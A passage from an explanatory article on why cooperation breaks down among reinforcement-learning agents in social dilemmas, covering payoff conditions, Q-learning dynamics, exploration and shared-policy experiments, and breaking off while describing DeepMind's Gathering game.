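# Why cooperation breaks down among reinforcement-learning agents that see only part of their world

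## What is a social dilemma for learning agents, and what can be hidden from them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes something of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones because a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward one step ahead by $\gamma$, a reward two steps ahead by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The agent also has to explore, trying actions that do not currently look best to learn about them. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action that looks best otherwise.

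When several such agents share an environment and each collects its own reward, they often settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than cooperation would. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, or risks being exploited if it cooperates, even though all do better if all cooperate. Game theorists have studied social dilemmas since 1950, mostly with games small enough to fit in a table.

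### Three small games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument holds even if each player knows only its own payoffs.

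Two other games have a related structure. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The table uses the standard notation, in which $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $S$ is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, $T$ is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection. The numbers come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the paper that carried these games over to deep reinforcement learning.

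| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed, $T-R$ | Fear, $P-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A two-player game of this kind is a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
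3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, turn-taking would average 2 a round against 3.
4. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states that neither word refers to a feeling or thought process, and the same reading suits software.

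The two differences require different information. Suppose a player in the Stag Hunt believes its partner will cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating earns $4p$ on average and defecting earns $3p + (1-p)$, so cooperating is better when $p$ exceeds one half. Good evidence that the partner will cooperate is therefore enough to solve the problem. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no value of $p$ makes cooperating better, because even a player certain of its partner's cooperation earns more by defecting.

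### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

Evidence about the partner matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can then respond to what the other did. One such response is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only while the evidence suggests that the partner cooperates too. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won a tournament of computer programs organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A harsher strategy, GRIM, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for ever. The mathematician John Nash had already described GRIM in comments on the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with noticing that it is an equilibrium when play has no fixed end, meaning that if both players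 use it, neither gains by switching alone.

How patient must the players be? Suppose that each sees every move of the other and both play GRIM. A player that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player that defects earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, worth $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 3 \ge 4 - 3\gamma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

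With these payoffs, tit-for-tat has the same threshold. A player that defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so it breaks even at $\gamma = 1/3$. Nash also pointed out that a discount factor can stand for the chance that the game continues, so a one-in-three chance of another round would be enough.

Repetition changes the problem the players face, but it does not remove the bad outcome. Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium at every discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and each player chooses once between GRIM and permanent defection, two GRIM players get a discounted average of 3 each per round, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a GRIM player, the defector gets 1.3 and the GRIM player 0.9. There is no greed, because defecting against a GRIM player earns less than playing GRIM. A little fear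 remains, because GRIM does slightly worse than defection against a defector. The choice is therefore a Stag Hunt. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* makes this point generally about strategies that produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With these payoffs, GRIM is the better choice if the chance that the partner also plays it is above about 6 per cent.

Learning agents usually have a nominal discount factor well above one third. Leibo and colleagues used a default of 0.99, at which permanent cooperation would be worth 300 and defection followed by punishment 103. But they applied that factor to each time step, in games of 1,000 steps. If about 110 steps pass between an offence and its punishment, the effective discount factor is $0.99^{110}$, or roughly 0.33, and the threat no longer deters defection. The calculation also assumes that the agents have learned to retaliate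 and that each player sees the other's move without error. A single misread move can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other.

### From a table to a Markov game

In a table, cooperating is one move. An agent in a richer world has to learn how to cooperate, over many steps, and usually while seeing only its own surroundings. The standard model is the partially observable Markov game. For $N$ agents it consists of:

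- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, each a full description of the world at one moment;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, \vec a)$, the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when it is in state $s$ and the agents take the actions listed in $\vec a$, one for each agent;
- a reward function for each agent, with $r^i(s, \vec a)$ the number that agent $i$ collects when the actions $\vec a$ are taken together in state $s$;
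- an observation function $O: \mathcal{S} \times \{1,\dots,N\} \to \mathbb{R}^d$, which gives each agent its own view of the state as a list of $d$ numbers.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i$ maps each possible observation to probabilities over actions. From a starting state $s_0$, when the agents follow the joint policy $\vec\pi$, agent $i$ can expect the long-run payoff

$$V^i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec\pi}\big[\, r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2\, r^i_2 + \cdots \big],$$

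where $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent $i$ collects at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Recent work keeps this apparatus: *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) sets up its games with the same components. The two-by-two games are the special case with two players, a single state and nothing hidden.

A policy of this form depends only on the current observation. Tit-for-tat fits the definition only if the state includes the partner's last move and the agent can observe it. Otherwise the agent needs memory, which the definition leaves out.

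Leibo and colleagues defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperation and the other as defection. The long-run payoffs must satisfy the four conditions above from at least one state. $R$ is the long-run payoff when both agents follow cooperative policies, $T$ is the payoff of a defecting policy against a cooperative one, and so on. Because behaviour can be more or less cooperative, researchers have to decide which policies belong in each set. They choose a measure, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and set two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off are cooperative, policies above the upper one are defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

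The payoffs come from simulation. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents in conditions that produced peaceful behaviour and others in conditions that produced aggression. They sampled policies from both groups, ran an episode for each combination, entered the rewards in a two-by-two table, and repeated this until the averages settled. The resulting empirical payoff matrix describes the policies produced by training, so a more skilful defector than any in the sample could change $T$, and with it the type of game. The matrix also leaves out how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn, which can differ greatly between games with the same matrix.

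### More than two agents

A payoff matrix for five players has five dimensions, which makes it hard to read. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number $\ell$ of other cooperators. Let $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ be the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when $k$ agents in total cooperate. The two curves are then $R_c(\ell+1)$, the agent's average payoff if it cooperates, and $R_d(\ell)$, its average payoff if it defects.

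The Prisoner's Dilemma above extends neatly to five agents. Its payoffs are what results if everyone starts with 1 and each cooperator pays 1 to give its partner 3. Let the gift of 3 be shared equally among the four others:

| Other cooperators, $\ell$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Payoff for defecting | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

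An agent always earns 1 more by defecting, yet each agent earns 3 if all five cooperate and only 1 if all five defect. At least three agents must cooperate before a cooperator earns more than it would if everyone defected. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call this number the minimum viable coalition size and note that dilemmas with a larger minimum generally take more coordination to resolve.

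A sequential social dilemma with many players must meet three conditions. Universal cooperation must beat universal defection, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$. It must also beat being the lone cooperator, $R_c(N) > R_c(1)$ (Hughes and colleagues print $R_c(0)$, but with no cooperators there is no cooperator's payoff to average). Finally, the defectors' curve must lie above the cooperators' curve at the left end of the diagram (fear), the right end (greed), or both. This definition is slightly looser than the two-player one because it doesn't rule out profitable turn-taking. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defection is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon, with the harm arriving after the gain.

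### Conflicting incentives and missed coordination

Agents can also fail together when nobody has any reason to defect. Du and colleagues use football to illustrate the difference between coordination and cooperation problems. Players who care only about winning have a coordination problem. Their incentives agree, but they still have to find a good plan and fit their actions to it. If each player gets a bonus per goal, some will shoot when they should pass. If the opposing manager offers a large sum to whoever first scores an own goal, each player's incentives directly oppose the team's, and the players have a cooperation problem. They might know the winning strategy and still have reason to depart from it.

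Some definitions blur this distinction. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes social dilemmas as games in which independently optimised policies fail to reach the best outcome for the group. Taken alone, that wording would also cover a team with one shared reward whose members interfere with each other. The four payoff conditions do not fully separate the two cases either. A shared reward makes $T$ equal to $S$, so the third condition rules out greed, but fear can remain. For example, all four conditions hold if two teammates each get 2 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 when their choices differ.

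In practice, the two problems occur together. The Stag Hunt counts as a social dilemma because of fear, though both hunters agree on the best outcome. A cooperative policy may also contain coordination tasks, such as Leibo and colleagues' example of standing aside to let a partner through a narrow corridor. An agent that blocks the corridor may be selfish or just bad at coordinating, and its reward is often the same either way.

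### Four things an agent may not see

Partial observability means that an agent's observation leaves out something that affects its rewards. In the simplest case, the agent cannot see the full state of the world. For example, an agent with a narrow view may not know how much of a shared resource is left, so it cannot tell whether restraint is still worthwhile.

A partner's actions can also be hidden, because the observation function in the formal definition takes only the state as input. An agent sees another's move only if the move leaves a trace in the part of the state it can view, and it has to rely on such traces when deciding whether to retaliate. If a partner steals an apple out of view, for example, the agent can at most see that the apple is missing.

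Payoffs can also be hidden. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can ignore its partner's payoffs, but small changes to the game can make them matter. Suppose one player, Row, keeps the usual payoffs, but the other, Column, gets only 2 for exploiting a cooperator. Column now prefers to cooperate if Row cooperates. If Column can see Row's payoffs, it can work out that Row will defect, so it defects too. If it cannot see them, it has to guess, and it will cooperate whenever it thinks Row is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Row still defects, so when Column cooperates, Row gets 4 and Column gets 0.

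Researchers differ on how much agents should know about one another. The agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) know one another's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object that this information is available in simulation but rarely outside it, since cars from rival manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to each other. Their agents receive one another's observations and actions during training, but never one another's rewards.

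The last hidden item is the partner's learning. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, represent it as a function from everything an agent has observed so far to the policy it will use next. The function may always return the same policy, shift it slowly, or change it abruptly. A partner that has cooperated for a thousand rounds might be a fixed tit-for-tat player or a learner that has not yet discovered the reward for defecting. The best response depends on which it is, but the record is the same in both cases. Most agents in this literature do not try to tell the two apart. They are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. To such an agent, the environment's rules seem to change as the others learn, an effect called non-stationarity.

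These gaps can occur in any combination. In the main experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, every agent sees the full state but not the other agents' rewards or learned parameters. A result obtained with one thing hidden is therefore weak evidence about what happens when something else is hidden.

### Feedback loops and two kinds of breakdown

In a social feedback loop, one agent's behaviour changes what others do or learn, which then changes that agent's own incentives. Punishment can make such a loop support cooperation. Hughes and colleagues describe cooperators that lose reward whenever others get more than they do. These cooperators start to fine free-riders, which makes free-riding less rewarding. More agents then contribute, and contributing becomes more worthwhile for the original cooperators.

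The loop can also run the other way, towards more aggression. In the apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent can fire a beam that removes its rival for a while. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival never gets to gather apples alone, so one agent's aggression gives the other a reason to learn aggression, which in turn makes peaceful behaviour less rewarding for the first. Where beam use changed during training, it almost always rose. This is consistent with such a loop but doesn't prove it, because agents that were merely getting better at aiming would also fire more.

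Cooperation breakdown can mean that cooperation appears and then collapses, or that it never appears. The final scores may be the same in both cases, so you have to look at the course of training to distinguish them. The standard learners that Hughes and colleagues used as a baseline never found a good outcome for the group in either of their games, which is the second kind of breakdown. The way agents explore helps explain this. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma both favour defection and pick a random move one time in ten. Each then cooperates in 5 per cent of rounds, and both cooperate together about once in 400. An agent earns 0.15 on average when it cooperates, against 1.15 when it defects.

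## Why do agents that learn at the same time drift into defection?

Even two agents that remember nothing feel the pull towards defection. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $p$ in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partner cooperates with probability $q$, and each adjusts its own probability to raise its own average payoff. With the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the agent's average is

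$$V(p,q) = 3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 4(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 3q.$$

The gradient, the rate at which $V$ changes as $p$ rises and $q$ stays fixed, is $-1$. It doesn't depend on $q$, so an agent that follows the gradient lowers $p$ to zero whatever its partner does. The partner's formula is the same with $p$ and $q$ swapped, so both agents end up defecting.

For any payoffs, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p} = -\big[\,q\,(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)\,\big],$$

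which is greed weighted by the chance that the partner cooperates, plus fear weighted by the chance that it defects, with a minus sign in front. In the Stag Hunt this comes to $2q-1$, so two agents that both start above one half climb to full cooperation.

Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each start by cooperating with probability one half and lower that probability by 0.1 at each step. At each step, an agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from its partner's. After five steps, each agent's expected payoff has fallen from 2 to 1 per round, although every change was an improvement given what the other agent was doing. The loss comes from the payoff term $3q$, where $q$ is the partner's probability of cooperating. An independent learner's gradient omits this term because the agent doesn't control $q$. Opponent shaping tries to restore it by accounting for how the partner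 will learn.

### Q-learning without memory

Many of the experiments use Q-learning, which does not follow this gradient directly. A Q-learner keeps a number $Q(o,a)$ for each observation $o$ and action $a$. It estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes $a$ now and then acts as well as it can. After each step the learner corrects the entry for the action it took:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a) \Big].$$

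Here $r$ is the reward, $o'$ is the next observation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. The part before the minus sign is the target, which combines the reward the agent received with its current estimate of the value of what comes next.

A Q-learner updates only its rating of the action it just took, and this can make two memoryless Q-learners look like cooperators. Suppose both rate cooperation higher and cooperate in most rounds. Occasional exploratory defections earn 4 and slowly raise the rating of defection. When it passes the rating of cooperation, both start defecting and each earns 1. The rating of defection then drops quickly because both agents now defect every round. The rating of cooperation is still high from when both cooperated, so they go back to cooperating.

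In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern can last only if the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ is below $1-\sqrt{c/b}$, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$. The standard payoffs correspond to $b=3$ and $c=1$, which puts the limit at about 0.42. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formula predicts that both agents prefer cooperation about 97 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that the two agents start with identical estimates and learn in small steps. Since defection remains the better action throughout, Geng and colleagues attribute the agents' preference for cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates.

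Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found something similar with softmax exploration, in which the chance of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Raising a parameter called the temperature makes the actions more equally likely. Under some conditions their agents seemed to have settled into cooperation permanently, but this was a long transient phase that a partner could exploit. So an experimenter who stops training early could report cooperation as stable when a longer run would have shown it collapse.

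### Why mutual tit-for-tat does not last

An agent that observes both players' previous moves can retaliate, and that threat is enough to keep two patient tit-for-tat players cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake. Patient learners don't end up cooperating this way, because they explore.

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and B makes one exploratory defection while A cooperates. Each agent copies the other's last move, so A should now defect and B should cooperate. If A retaliates, it earns 4, then 0, then 4 and so on, worth $4/(1-\gamma^2)$. If A keeps cooperating instead, both return to cooperation and A earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, which is more when $3(1+\gamma) > 4$, or $\gamma > 1/3$. The threat of retaliation deters defection under exactly the same condition, so whenever the threat works, an agent does better by not carrying it out. A learner that visits this situation often enough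 will learn not to retaliate and become an unconditional cooperator, and the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time. Geng and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that for $\gamma$ below one third the best response to tit-for-tat is to defect always.

With one round of memory, only three strategies are stable when both agents use them and explore little. Permanent defection and GRIM are stable under the same conditions as before, though GRIM here cooperates only after a round in which both agents cooperated. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both agents made the same move and defects otherwise. It is stable only if $\gamma > 1/2$, because an agent that defects against it gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3.

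Exploration affects these strategies very differently. To a partner that observes only moves, an exploratory defection is indistinguishable from a betrayal. If each agent picks a random move one time in ten, the long-run results in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma are:

| Strategy of both agents | Rounds in which both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.25% | 1.10 |
| GRIM | 2.5% | 1.15 |
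| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 2.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 82% | 2.73 |

Two GRIM players stop cooperating whenever either of them defects while exploring, which happens in about one round in ten. They resume only when both happen to cooperate in the same round, about one round in 400. With win-stay, lose-shift, a stray defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which the players usually cooperate again.

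Even this strategy has a limit. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, derived the general condition for its stability under exploration, which for the standard payoffs reduces to

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The discount factor has to exceed 0.62 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.78 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. When $\varepsilon$ is above roughly 0.29, no discount factor is high enough, because the partner's next move depends so weakly on the agent's last one that cooperating no longer brings enough cooperation in return.

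### A few rounds with a changing partner

Stability determines where learning can settle, but agents also have to get there, and they learn their estimates from partners whose behavior has since changed. Let agent A have $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Until now, its partner B has cooperated whatever A did, apart from rare exploratory defections. A has therefore learned that defecting is worth about $4/(1-0.8) = 20$ in every situation, and that cooperating now and defecting from the next round on is worth about $3 + 0.8 \times 20 = 19$.

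B now switches to tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 15 and defecting is worth 13.6, so A should cooperate. The table shows six rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection. A always takes the action with the higher estimate.

| Round | Last moves (A, B) | A's estimates for C and D | Moves (A, B) | A's reward | A's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
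| 1 | C, C | 19 and 20 | D, C | 4 | D stays at 20 |
| 2 | D, C | 19 and 20 | D, D | 1 | D falls to 18.5 |
| 3 | D, D | 19 and 20 | D, D | 1 | D falls to 18.5 |
| 4 | D, D | 19 and 18.5 | C, D | 0 | C falls to 17.5 |
| 5 | C, D | 19 and 20 | D, C | 4 | D falls to 19.6 |
| 6 | D, C | 19 and 18.5 | C, D | 0 | C falls to 17.3 |

In round 2, for example, the target is $1 + 0.8 \times 20 = 17$, and the estimate moves halfway from 20 to 17. In round 1 nothing changes, because the reward is still 4 and A learned its estimate of what follows when B forgave everything. B punishes the defection a round later, which lowers a different estimate. After six rounds the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is still 20, and A won't correct it until it next defects from that situation. Both times A tried to cooperate, B retaliated for A's earlier defections, so the estimates for cooperating have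 dropped.

If B were also learning, it would have just as much reason to stop cooperating, because over these six rounds each agent averaged 2.5 when it defected and 0 when it cooperated. Here the social feedback loop reinforces defection. A defects because its estimates are outdated, B learns from those defections that cooperating earns less than defecting, and A then learns the same from B's response.

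This happens because each agent's environment is non-stationary, changing as the other agents learn. A single Q-learner in an environment with fixed rules is guaranteed to reach correct estimates, given enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate. Goll and colleagues explain that an independent learner has no such guarantee. They also found that a higher discount factor alone could make two memoryless learners oscillate without ever settling on a policy. Salustowicz, Wiering and Schmidhuber (1998) had already treated non-stationarity as a form of partial observability.

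### Sandholm and Crites

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an early test of whether a changing partner is the obstacle. They paired a variety of Q-learners with either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, so the trouble in the six rounds above is temporary if B keeps its strategy. According to Sandholm and Crites, they all had difficulties against another learner because its adaptation made the environment non-stationary and because, unlike tit-for-tat, it did not start with a policy designed to encourage cooperation.

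The contrast is good evidence because the game and the learners stayed the same while the partner changed. It doesn't fully isolate non-stationarity, since a learning partner is both less predictable than tit-for-tat and less likely to reward cooperation.

Sandholm and Crites also varied how much history an agent observed, how long it explored, and whether it stored its estimates in a lookup table or a recurrent neural network. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. The advantage of the tables is a little surprising, because a recurrent network can in theory retain information from any earlier round. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the trials had too few iterations and too little exploration for much cooperation to emerge. Their own agents, when they updated after every round, needed on the order of a million steps. Some of the 1996 agents may therefore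 have failed to cooperate only because the trials ended too soon.

### When noise in learning helps

A learner estimates the value of an action from a limited sample of rounds, so its updates scatter around the average update it would make with unlimited experience. Barfuss and Meylahn found that this scatter roughly doubled how often their agents learned to cooperate.

They studied a close relative of Q-learning in which agents remember one round. First they let each agent jump straight to its best response to the other's current strategy. At most 1.6 per cent of starting points then led to the cooperative strategy, win-stay, lose-shift. Next they had the agents take small steps, with perfect information about the average result of each action. Up to 40 or 50 per cent of runs from 250 random starting points then reached win-stay, lose-shift, provided that neither the learning rate nor the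 exploration rate was much above 0.1. Finally they had the agents learn from batches of a few thousand sampled rounds. Out of 1,000 runs, the share in win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 per cent. These runs used a learning rate of 0.3, which tended to favour defection in the noiseless version, so the difference in settings probably doesn't explain the gain.

Scatter can help by moving agents out of defection they would otherwise stay in. It can also move them out of cooperation, so its effect depends on which of the two is easier to leave. Geng and colleagues showed this in a Stag Hunt, where both outcomes are stable. The scatter shrinks with the square root of the batch size, and agents that started in defection moved to cooperation sooner when their batches were smaller. Barfuss and Meylahn found no such simple rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents achieved the best combination of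 speed and cooperation with batches of about 3,000 to 5,000 rounds. Learning after every round, which is noisier still, took about ten times as long.

This noise differs from exploration, though both are random. Noise in the updates changes an agent's estimates but not its behaviour between updates. Exploration changes what the agent does, and so what its partner experiences. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, an exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while a very low rate slowed learning.

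Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift with little or no exploration. The two players are copies that share one table of value estimates, and the initial estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than experience will justify. While both defect, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until it is below the untested estimate for cooperating. Because the copies share a table, they switch to cooperation in the same round and each earns 3. Two agents with separate tables might switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would earn 0. The proof requires optimistic estimates in particular entries of the table, and in simulations without them the agents did not reach the cooperative strategy. Cooperation also failed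 when each player chose its lower-rated action one time in five.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, blame the combination of exploration and a shared policy. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose edges wrap around. At every step, each agent chooses one action, plays it against its four neighbours and receives the average payoff. Each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent that exploits a cooperator gets $1 + D$, and the cooperator gets $-D$. Weng and Lee call $D$ payoff harshness, and it measures both the greed and the fear in the game. They tested values from 0.10 to 0.40, all milder than the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, which has $D = 0.5$ on the same scale.

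All the agents share one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from an observation, and it learns from their combined experience. Each agent observes only its own last action and those of its four neighbours. The agents explore using softmax, with a temperature that falls linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measured exploration strength as the average temperature over the first half of those steps. They then switched learning off and recorded how often the agents cooperated over 5,000 further steps at a temperature of 0.10, averaging over 30 random seeds.

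Cooperation fell steadily as exploration became stronger or payoffs became harsher, and it fell furthest when both were high. It also fell with stronger exploration on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents and with other network sizes, discount factors and optimisation methods. This decline, which Weng and Lee call a collapse, is a difference between runs with different settings. They measured cooperation only after training ended, so their results don't show whether it appeared and then collapsed or never appeared.

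At $D = 0.25$, the gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration strength increased, while the estimates stayed within bounds. Weng and Lee conclude that learning converged to a network that hardly distinguishes the two actions. With softmax at a temperature of 0.10, an agent chooses the two actions about equally often when the gap is much smaller than 0.10. Some of what looks like a learned preference for defection may therefore be indifference. In an appendix, they repeat the test with the temperature set to 1, which they describe as greedy choice. But greedy choice needs a temperature near zero, and in their softmax formula a temperature of 1 makes choices more random than 0.10 does, so the repeated test doesn't show whether the agents prefer defection or are indifferent.

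Weng and Lee attribute the decline to how a shared network handles conflicting experience. Agents in different surroundings all update the same estimates, and the best response to the same five actions can change during training. To test this explanation, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each exploration strength, they looked for the harshest payoffs at which cooperation stayed above a cut-off. As exploration increased, this limit fell steadily with one network, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered.

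They take the recovery as evidence that less sharing protects cooperation. But splitting the network made the agents cooperate far less to begin with, so the cut-off was 15 per cent cooperation for the ten networks, compared with 55 per cent for the single one. The grouped agents did respond differently to exploration, but they also had less cooperation to lose. Each group's network also learned from a tenth as many agents, which could itself have affected the result. And in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, sharing lets the two players switch to cooperation together. The proof covers only one pair of players learning with a table, so it doesn't show that sharing is harmless among 900 agents, but it does show that sharing isn't always harmful.

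The other test changed what the agents could observe. Adding the current temperature to the observation helped a little at low and moderate exploration but did harm at high exploration. Adding a coarse signal of training progress helped a lot, but only in a narrow middle range. With both signals, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased. This is the study's best evidence that hidden information matters, because Weng and Lee kept the payoffs, the learning method and the network of neighbours the same. An agent with these inputs can keep what it learned in the noisy early period separate from what it learns later.

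Oddly, it took both signals. The temperature falls in a straight line throughout training, so within a run either signal can largely be inferred from the other. If missing information were the whole problem, one of them should have been nearly enough. Weng and Lee did not try adding inputs that carry no information, which would have shown whether a larger input changes learning in some other way.

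The network's size does not seem to be the problem either, despite the paper's mention of limited capacity. The network has 96 hidden units and needs to store two values for each of the 32 possible observations that its five binary inputs allow. Agents with larger networks cooperated more when exploration was weak, but not when it was strong. Old data in the replay buffer, which stores the past experience the network learns from, is not an obvious cause either. The buffer holds 90,000 experiences, so 900 agents fill it in 100 steps, and larger buffers were associated with more cooperation when exploration was weak.

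Weng and Lee are inconsistent about which networks of neighbours destroy cooperation. They state in their abstract that random networks eliminate it, but in their results section the curve for a random network, in which every agent has four randomly chosen neighbours, nearly coincides with the curve for the grid. The curve that stays low throughout is the one for the small-world network, where most links are local and a few are long. The results section is more reliable because it reports the measured curves. The finding is still strange, because a small-world network lies between a grid and a random network. One possible reason is that agents in the small-world network have four neighbours only on average, while each agent's observation has room for exactly four. Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008), in *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network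 Topologies*, found that cooperation among Q-learners stayed fairly stable across random, regular, small-world and other networks, so small-world links do not generally destroy cooperation among Q-learners.

Strong early exploration does not always do lasting damage. In one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, two Q-learners with separate tables learned win-stay, lose-shift even though they started out defecting in every situation and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. Their payoffs were favourable, with a benefit five times the cost, but $D = 0.25$ corresponds to the same ratio. A more important difference may be that each of those agents had one partner and observed both moves on which that partner's next choice depended. On the grid, an agent can punish a defecting neighbour only by defecting against the other three as well, and those three see the defection but not what provoked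 it. Every network that Weng and Lee tried had an average of four neighbours per agent, so their experiments can't show how much this contributes to the decline.

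## What did the resource games of 2017 and 2018 show about scarcity and overuse?

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind built games in which agents move around a grid, collect apples or chase prey, and can fire beams at one another. Weng and Lee's grid had one action for cooperating and another for defecting, but no action in these games is labelled as either. The games also have settings that a payoff table lacks, such as how quickly apples grow back, and changing them changes what an agent gains by harming the others.

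### Gathering and the value of removing a rival

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Gathering, a game in which each apple collected gives a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a fixed time. Firing brings no reward or penalty but takes time, so an agent's only reason to attack is to have the apples to itself.

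An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It receives this view as a small colour image in which it appears blue and its rival red. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. Each agent trains its own deep Q-network, which has two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent acts entirely at random at first, and the share of its actions that are random then falls steadily to one in ten. Training lasts 40 million steps.

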